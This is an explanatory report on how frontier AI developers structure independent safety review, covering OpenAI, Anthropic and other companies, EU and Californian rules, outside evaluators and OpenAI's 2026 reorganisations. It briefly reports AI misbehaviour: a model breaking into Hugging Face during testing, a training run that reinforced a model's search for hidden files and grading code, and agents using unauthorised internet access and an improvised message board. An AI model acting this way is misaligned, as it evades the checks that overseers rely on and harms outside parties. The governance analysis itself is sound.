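Much the same conditions come up in all three industries. Most of the evidence comes from investigations of disasters and from organisations that investigators already admired, so nobody knows which condition matters most or whether all of them are necessary.

People outside the research department should set a reviewer's pay, promotion and budget. An AI company's safety staff may also own shares in it, so refusing approval could cost them money even if nobody meant to punish them. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), Caputo suggests giving safety teams dedicated funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. That would protect the team's budget, but not the value of its members' shares.

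Reviewers also need direct access to the board. Caputo describes how information could get lost under OpenAI's rules at the time. Its Preparedness team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed. If the team found a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to be a check on the chief executive, but it relied on information from groups the chief executive had chosen.

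A safety reviewer needs technical staff who can run their own tests, because access to the board is of little use without findings to report. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical employees and its own laboratories. Its staff followed a rocket from the first design requirements until after the flight, so they didn't have to rely on a summary just before launch. Schuett notes that few people know both auditing and AI, so an AI company would find this hard to copy quickly.

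An independent safety reviewer also needs real power to stop work. In 2002 a task force proposed that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety office each hold one of three "keys" to a shuttle launch, so that any of them could prevent it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations and intervene after launch.

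The burden of proof can matter as much as the veto. A safety reviewer at an AI company should be able to refuse approval because the researchers haven't shown that a model is safe. If the reviewer has to show that it is dangerous, the research team can get approval by withholding a test, much as shuttle managers refused to get pictures.

#### Protection from dismissal

Anyone who uses these powers may lose their job. Caputo proposes borrowing a solution from independent agencies, parts of the US government that the president doesn't fully control. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for good cause. This makes it harder for a president to push for lower interest rates before an election and harm the economy later.

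Caputo would give similar protection to the members of OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group. The board would have to ratify their appointments, whereas under OpenAI's arrangement the chief executive only had to consult the board. Caputo also criticises the yearly rotation of the advisory group's members, which leaves them little time to gain experience. The director of the Navy's reactor programme, by comparison, serves for at least eight years.

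Caputo acknowledges that this would slow decisions and take resources from work on AI's benefits. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies operate outside the president's control, but Caputo replies that this objection is weaker for companies. There is an argument for letting a president direct agencies because a president is supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI company's leaders have a profit motive that can conflict with the public interest.

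Protecting reviewers from dismissal makes it harder for the company to replace one who is wrong, careless or too cautious. Fixed terms limit the damage, and so would letting a named executive overrule a refusal on the record, as Griffin did. The definition of good cause should allow a company to dismiss someone who leaks a model's weights, but not let it use a vague charge of misconduct to remove a reviewer who refuses approval.

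A safety reviewer's protections depend on a board that can stand up to the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. If those directors had promised to protect a safety reviewer, their successors might not have kept the promise.

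Caputo concludes that AI companies would need outside regulation even with independent safety teams. The Navy director's term and the ban on interfering with Boeing's certification staff both have the force of law, so managers can't cancel them during a dispute. A frontier developer can create most of the conditions for independence by itself, but it can also remove them as soon as a refusal becomes expensive, unless a law or a binding contract prevents this.

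## Who can approve or block a model at today's AI developers

At most frontier developers, safety staff advise and senior managers decide. Anthropic comes closest to an exception, because its policy requires both the chief executive and a designated safety officer to approve decisions. These company policies show who is supposed to decide, and each company wrote its own and can change it.

### OpenAI: the safety group advises and the chief executive decides

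OpenAI sets out its decision rights in an appendix to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Before a launch the framework covers, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a danger threshold, another on its safeguards. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

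The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. This person can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", so it can't delay a launch by repeatedly asking for more tests.

The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members and chair, decides whether to reappoint them after a year, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. The group therefore depends on the person it advises for its membership, money and influence.

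The company gets the full protection of a second required approval if the chief executive always follows the group's refusals, and none if the chief executive ignores them.

OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out if the chief executive overruled the group. Outsiders might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major launch but doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation.

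#### The board's safety committee

OpenAI's board has the strongest power to block a model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

In September 2024, OpenAI made this committee independent of management and said it could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it at the time. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

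The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure on several conditions, including that the committee could halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter stayed on as chair but had to give up any seat on the board of the business.

This is real authority, and a state official has an interest in preserving it. But a launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in, whereas at NASA a shuttle couldn't fly until the safety office had signed. The committee also relies largely on management to report problems, which was Caputo's main criticism of OpenAI's arrangements.

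### A dangerous model arrives before the new rules

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level of capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. It said it would halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused work on Astra, about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, and its largest training run, and it promised to rewrite its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

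Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements. So a company whose safety group only advises can still stop work quickly when its managers agree. The pause is little evidence of what would happen if safety staff wanted to stop work and managers didn't.

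On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI made the decision under its existing framework, which it had promised two weeks earlier to replace. Management was therefore deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed while one was waiting for approval, which is the kind of pressure that rules written in advance are supposed to prevent.

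Later OpenAI documents cover some of the same topics as the promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which the company does not appear to have published by early December 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that OpenAI should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing a framework to make this a rule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a safety review at each stage from research to release. It says that staff may refer decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and that the Foundation's safety committee oversees the process.

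These changes would move safety review earlier, which would help with accidents that happen before release. They wouldn't change who decides, unless the new framework also replaces the appendix.

### Anthropic: two people have to decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's job is to carry out the policy. This work includes approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, ensuring safety work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy in unclear cases.

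Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Its experts write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic's plans for developing and deploying models can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticisms to the board.

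Sending the criticisms along with the report lets directors see what the company's own experts disagreed about. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, allows the board's committee to ask for information but doesn't require anyone to send it dissenting views.

The officer seems to have a veto, since approving model decisions is part of the job. But Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two decision-makers disagree. The policy also has no fixed term for the officer, no protection from dismissal and no rule about who sets the officer's pay. A chief executive with the power to replace the officer could get around a refusal.

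Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require its Responsible Scaling Officer to come from outside research. In October 2024, the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models well and is hard to ignore, but is also responsible for research whose results need approval.

Anthropic partly makes up for this with other ways to raise concerns. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who can receive these complaints must be someone who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were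 wise.

#### Approval that depends on judgement

Who decides matters more as the evidence gets harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two honest people will usually agree about a model that is far from a threshold, but when it is close, their answers depend on how cautious they are and what they stand to lose if the model has reached it.

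The February rewrite of the policy also gave the decision-makers more discretion. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now makes some commitments for itself and presents the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI development proceeds.

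Anthropic still has some firm commitments to delay. If it develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's own managers would judge whether these conditions are met.

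### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, also has a say in some safety decisions. It began with five trustees, whose backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy. They are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust will keep this power when Anthropic sells shares to the public. The company's founders will control most other shareholder votes.

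Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal risk analysis is an argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the approval requirement as an extra commitment for special cases.

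It makes sense to check this argument about competitors more carefully, because any company in a race can use it and every competitor's launch strengthens it. But whether the rule applies depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes, not on how dangerous the model is. If the chief executive and the officer decided that a very risky model was justified by its benefits alone, the rule wouldn't require anyone else's approval. They would also presumably be the first to judge whether the argument about competitors had played a "major" role.

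Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the trust has been able to require an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, which rules out relatives, romantic partners and housemates. They must keep trade secrets confidential but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

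Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report on a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report has such omissions, so the board or the trust can require a review even if managers disagree.

These reviews come too late to work as a sign-off. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It asks for comments within 30 days, so the public might read the criticism more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

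The trust's position also depends on documents that can change. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. One gave the trust its new powers over outside review. Another reduced access to unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, which Anthropic said it needed to do to protect very sensitive information as the company grew. The board approves such changes after consulting the trust, which can't veto them but can influence them by choosing most of the directors.

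### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An earlier version gave examples of bodies that could do this, including Google DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. The approval requirement appears to give these bodies the power to block a release, but Google doesn't explain in the framework who appoints them or who can overrule them.

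Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) is clearer about who decides. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, who make the final decision themselves or delegate it. Whoever decides must consider whether staff have reduced the risk enough and whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Because these executives work on governance and don't build the models, Microsoft's arrangement is closer to having a separate approver than OpenAI's is, although the executives still work for a company that wants to sell its products.

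Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, leaves the decision to a leadership team. Researchers, product staff and other reviewers assess the risk, and the leaders can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

In the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each major area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Naming an owner makes it harder for people to assume that someone else is dealing with a danger. But xAI didn't state that these owners could stop a release.

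The table applies the five questions about independence to the main reviewers. A dash means that the company's framework gives no clear answer.

| Reviewer | Chosen by | Answers to | Power | Information | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | Recommends | Reports on capabilities and safeguards; can ask for more tests | Set by chief executive or delegate |
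| OpenAI's board safety committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Can halt a release | Can demand reports from management | – |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | – | – | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Full Risk Report and colleagues' criticisms | – |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Independent of management | Must approve in special cases | Regular briefings; can require outside review | – |
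| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | – | – | Decide whether the safety case is adequate | The safety case | – |
| Microsoft's AI governance executives | Company management | Company management | Make the final decision | Test results and a staff recommendation | – |
| Meta's leadership team | Company management | Company management | Makes the final decision | Risk assessments from staff | – |
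| xAI's risk owners | Company management | Company management | No stated veto | – | – |

OpenAI separates safety advice from research through an advisory group, whose members come from several departments and can disagree with the people who built a model. The chief executive still has the authority to approve or block the model. Anthropic's officer shares authority over approval but need not be separate from research or management. Only OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust have both authority and independence from management, and they mostly consider what the company brings to them, at a late stage.

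The last column has the fewest entries, although funding problems were one of the main reasons NASA's safety offices failed. A company could protect its reviewers' budgets without saying so publicly, but then neither staff nor outsiders could tell if it stopped.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint body that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. Its history is the best-documented case of AI developers bypassing an approver with formal authority.

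Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and used OpenAI's models in its own products. The two companies set up the Deployment Safety Board to jointly review launches by either company. On paper, the board had more power than an advisory group because the companies had agreed to get its approval before launching.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that some of them had, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand, though the board approved them later.

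The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account in March 2025, drawn from Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. The directors learned about the tests in India when an employee mentioned the tests to one director in a hallway.

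Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, didn't need the safety board's review. According to Hagey, when Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that.

These accounts come mostly from people who had fallen out with the company, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the most serious part. One company ran a test without asking the safety board, and an executive allegedly reported an approval that didn't exist and an exemption that no lawyer had given, so nobody had to overrule the board in any of the three cases.

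A veto fails in these situations no matter how independent its holders are. A fairly inexpensive fix is for engineers to build approval into the release system, so that nobody can give users access to a model until an approver has entered a decision. Directors could then look at the recorded decisions without asking an executive. Many software companies already use a similar system for ordinary code changes. Tests with a small number of users would need to go through the same system, since the launch in India was a test.

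### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring separation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter closely follows the three lines model that banks use. The chapter divides responsibility for an AI model's most serious risks, which it calls systemic risks, into four jobs.

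| Job | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership (managing the risk) | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who is not responsible for research or product development |
| Assurance (checking that the system works) | Internal auditors or a similar party, sometimes with help from outside |

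A company that divides the jobs this way can presume that it meets the requirement, but companies can also try to meet it in other ways. Since July 2026, one executive at OpenAI has been in charge of both research and safety. Under this description, that executive couldn't do the monitoring job, but OpenAI could give it to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

The code supports independent advice more than independent approval. It separates monitoring and checking from research but leaves risk management with the people who run research. A company could follow it and still let its head of research approve every model, as long as another executive did the monitoring and could report to the board.

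California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these procedures. The law doesn't specify who should approve a model, so a company can comply by publishing a framework that leaves every decision to the chief executive.

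The Californian law affects decision rights mainly by giving companies more reason to respect them. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel whose reports reach the company's directors. For a company that earns billions of dollars, protecting employees who report dangers may matter more than the penalty.

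#### How the companies divide responsibility in law

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet both sets of rules. It sets a lower threshold for harm than the older Preparedness Framework. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the Preparedness Framework.

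OpenAI assigns compliance in California to its American operating company and compliance in Europe to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risks for European purposes. It doesn't name an executive responsible for monitoring. It refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a launch, and the framework leaves the chief executive in charge of that decision.

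The Irish directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a power, and a refusal wouldn't stop the company from training the model or using it in the United States. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the document and present important ones to the Foundation's safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight". At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the company's policy.

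Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company wrote a separate framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another that they actually mean. The officer's approval and the trust's powers are in the voluntary policy, so California may not be able to enforce them unless Anthropic repeats them in the SB 53 framework.

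### Outside evaluators with "employee-like access"

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. This could solve a problem with every arrangement described so far, which is that the independent people depend on management to tell them what is going on.

Anthropic made the promise first, and Altman followed on September 12. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

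| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

The evaluators will have much more access than outsiders usually get. Depending on the task, they can use unreleased models, saved versions from partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to some of the researchers. METR can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it is examining. This is much more than it had for its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, when it relied mainly on written answers.

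But the evaluators have much less access than employees do. None of them can read Slack, where staff message each other. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to speak to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee.

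The rule that evaluators can talk only to approved employees could do the most damage. An employee with a worrying finding is unlikely to mention it if the company will know about the conversation beforehand. Evaluators will also tend to hear the account the company prefers. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

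The engagements are also short. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to study internal incidents, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower project. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than inspection.

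Apollo negotiated useful rules about publication. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the two reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

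None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Such an evaluator would ask, for example, whether the chief executive had overruled the Safety Advisory Group and why. Anthropic's yearly review by an outside firm covers part of this, but only looks at procedure.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms offer less than Altman promised. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors had bargained with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that colleagues couldn't explain why this was necessary after such a public commitment. The three have reason to be critical of their former employer, but the published terms support their main point.

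thezvi thinks Anthropic hasn't fully kept its promise either. He thinks both companies mean well but have found that evaluators with real access see valuable trade secrets. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based partly on internal data. METR saw the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the published report, because it could have helped other developers move faster.

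Trade secrets are a fair reason to limit what evaluators publish, but a weaker reason to limit what they see, because evaluators could sign the same confidentiality agreements as the employees who read the company's Slack. A company has better grounds to worry that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry ideas between them. It could reduce that risk by having particular evaluators work with only one company for a fixed period.

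Even an evaluator with complete access couldn't stop a training run or a release. If METR found serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, it could tell OpenAI and eventually the public, but OpenAI's managers would decide whether to continue. A company could give such findings more weight by sending them directly to the body that can halt a release (at OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee) and requiring that body to respond before the model moves to its next stage.

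## The case for keeping safety staff inside research, and OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

Supporters of embedding safety staff in research doubt premise 5, that a reviewer in another unit can still know enough to judge a model. They also think the most useful safety work is finding and fixing problems while a model is still being developed, which a reviewer who can only approve or refuse doesn't do. OpenAI moved towards their view in 2026, when it put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research.

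### What people inside a research team can do

Researchers make decisions that affect safety, such as which behaviour to reward during training, months before anyone has a finished model to approve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which a model tried more and more often to find hidden files or the code that graded its work, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. A reviewer who first saw the model after training could have refused to approve it, but someone who read its transcripts during the run might have changed the rewards before the behaviour became established.

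Another early decision is how a model will reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write less of it down. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, worked with colleagues on a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An approver who waits for a finished model might hear about such a design only after the company has spent months on it, when it would be hardest to abandon.

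Outsiders also struggle to question specialists, as NASA's safety staff did during Columbia's last flight. AI research changes quickly, so a reviewer who stopped doing research two years ago may never have used the training method under review.

Researchers may also keep vague doubts from a reviewer whose only power is to delay a launch, because mentioning one risks losing weeks of work. They might happily mention the same doubt to a colleague at the next desk who will help find the cause. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much AI researchers hold back from reviewers.

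In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an AI agent using an improvised message board and instances of unauthorised internet access. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after agents had overloaded the same system, but OpenAI found that the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board. Supporters of embedding would expect this sort of failure to pass information between teams, though clear rules about whom to tell might also have prevented it without anyone changing teams.

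Software companies face a similar choice between having a separate group test finished programs for security and placing security specialists with the programmers. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argues that warnings sent to a central team can be filed without being acted on, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams and called it an improvement. The article names none of them and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence that the move works.

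The example from Premise 3, with its 90 safe and 10 unsafe proposals, shows roughly how much early fixes could help. If embedded staff made eight of the ten unsafe proposals safe before submission, a single reviewer would approve an average of 0.4 unsafe proposals and about 88 safe ones. Without the fixes, two reviewers who must agree would also approve an average of 0.4 unsafe proposals, but only about 73 safe ones. Fixing eight of the ten would be difficult, since the staff would have to notice the problems first.

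### Shared deadlines, loyalties and blind spots

Early knowledge helps only if somebody acts on it. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, and they added no security measures. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) bases this account on the messages and on the workers, whom it doesn't name.

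The executives made this decision, not the employees' own colleagues, so they might have given the same answer to a separate safety office that could only advise. But the decision shows how a company can override a warning from someone close to the work to meet a release date. A person whose manager and teammates all need the launch would find it even harder to keep objecting.

Responsibilities overlapped at the top of the company too. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Zeff reported in Wired in July 2026 that Brockman was also leading the product teams. An executive with both roles has to weigh product delays against security risks.

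Embedded staff can also lose their independence without pressure from managers, much as the quick learners in March's simulation soon adopted the official view. A safety specialist who spends a year with a research team will learn which odd test results the team regards as noise, and will probably start to ignore them too.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He criticised the company for fixing problems only after they emerged and wanted it to learn from the redundancy in nuclear engineering and aviation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed to change the company's thinking, but that its speed made this next to impossible. His is only one person's experience, but it is a reason to doubt that safety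 staff will gradually change a research organisation by working inside it.

### OpenAI dissolves three teams

Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams whose work related to safety or the company's mission. Two of them had responsibilities that included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

| Team | Job | Dissolved | What followed |
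|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely | May 2024 | Both of its leaders left OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Its leader resigned and other teams absorbed it |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | February 2026 | Its seven staff moved to other teams and its leader became "chief futurist" |

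None of these teams approved models, so closing them didn't remove a safety sign-off. The closures are better evidence of how well a separate team can keep its people and resources. Fortune reported in 2024 that Superalignment never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

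Many others left one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. He thought that people were individually giving up.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote when he left that no frontier developer was ready for AGI and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. Part of the team's work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage didn't specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

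OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half, from September 2024 until early 2026, when Platformer broke the news in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Çıtak (2026) noted in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI was by then spreading safety and mission work across its research and product groups.

Superalignment had its own name, leaders and research programme, but these did not protect it, which is a problem for supporters of separation. They can reply that it lacked a guaranteed budget, one of their main conditions. Supporters of embedding also have to explain why staff from a weak team would have more influence if they were spread among stronger teams.

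### July 2026: safety moves under a research executive

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

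Chen gave two reasons in the memo, which Zeff saw: OpenAI was training models more often and the time between releases had become much shorter, which together made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a public statement, Chen added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

These are sensible reasons for involving safety staff sooner. If a company releases models every few weeks, a reviewer who needs a month to understand each one will always be behind. But shorter cycles also leave less time to argue and put the executive in charge of research under more pressure to finish. In the statement, Chen promises safety staff a bigger role in launch decisions, but not the power to refuse a launch.

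Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but the published accounts don't give his reasons, so it's unclear whether he left in protest. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* presents the merger as a repeat of an earlier one, so OpenAI's safety teams may not have been very separate from research before the reorganisation.

### August 2026: the dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for severe risks, which brought it closer to approving them than any of the three teams OpenAI had dissolved earlier. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior people in existing teams, with separate leaders for biological and cyber risks. The reported explanation was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).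 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Neither side disputes that specialist leaders are now responsible for different kinds of risk, and OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. The remaining disagreement, which is partly about wording, is whether a group of specialists with a common boss still counts as the Preparedness team.

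By April 2025, OpenAI had already divided preparedness work among several teams, according to a spokesperson, with the Safety Advisory Group handling its governance. The preparedness team's head had by then moved to another job in the company. The next head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran the team for about five months before moving to work on AI that improves itself. The repeated changes of leader may have weakened the team as much as any reorganisation.

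TNW worries that no single team now sees every part of a safety problem. If a model hacked out of a test environment to cheat on its task, a cyber specialist might study the hacking while an alignment researcher studied the cheating. Jain could combine their findings if the specialists report to her, as OpenAI says. She reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

OpenAI's arrangement isn't quite embedding. If the specialists report to the head of safety, research managers don't control their appraisals, which removes one of the main objections to embedding. The conflict of interest moves two levels up, to an executive who wants both a safe model and a finished one. The Safety Advisory Group still has a separate route to the chief executive, at least formally.

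### October 2026: three safety researchers lose their jobs

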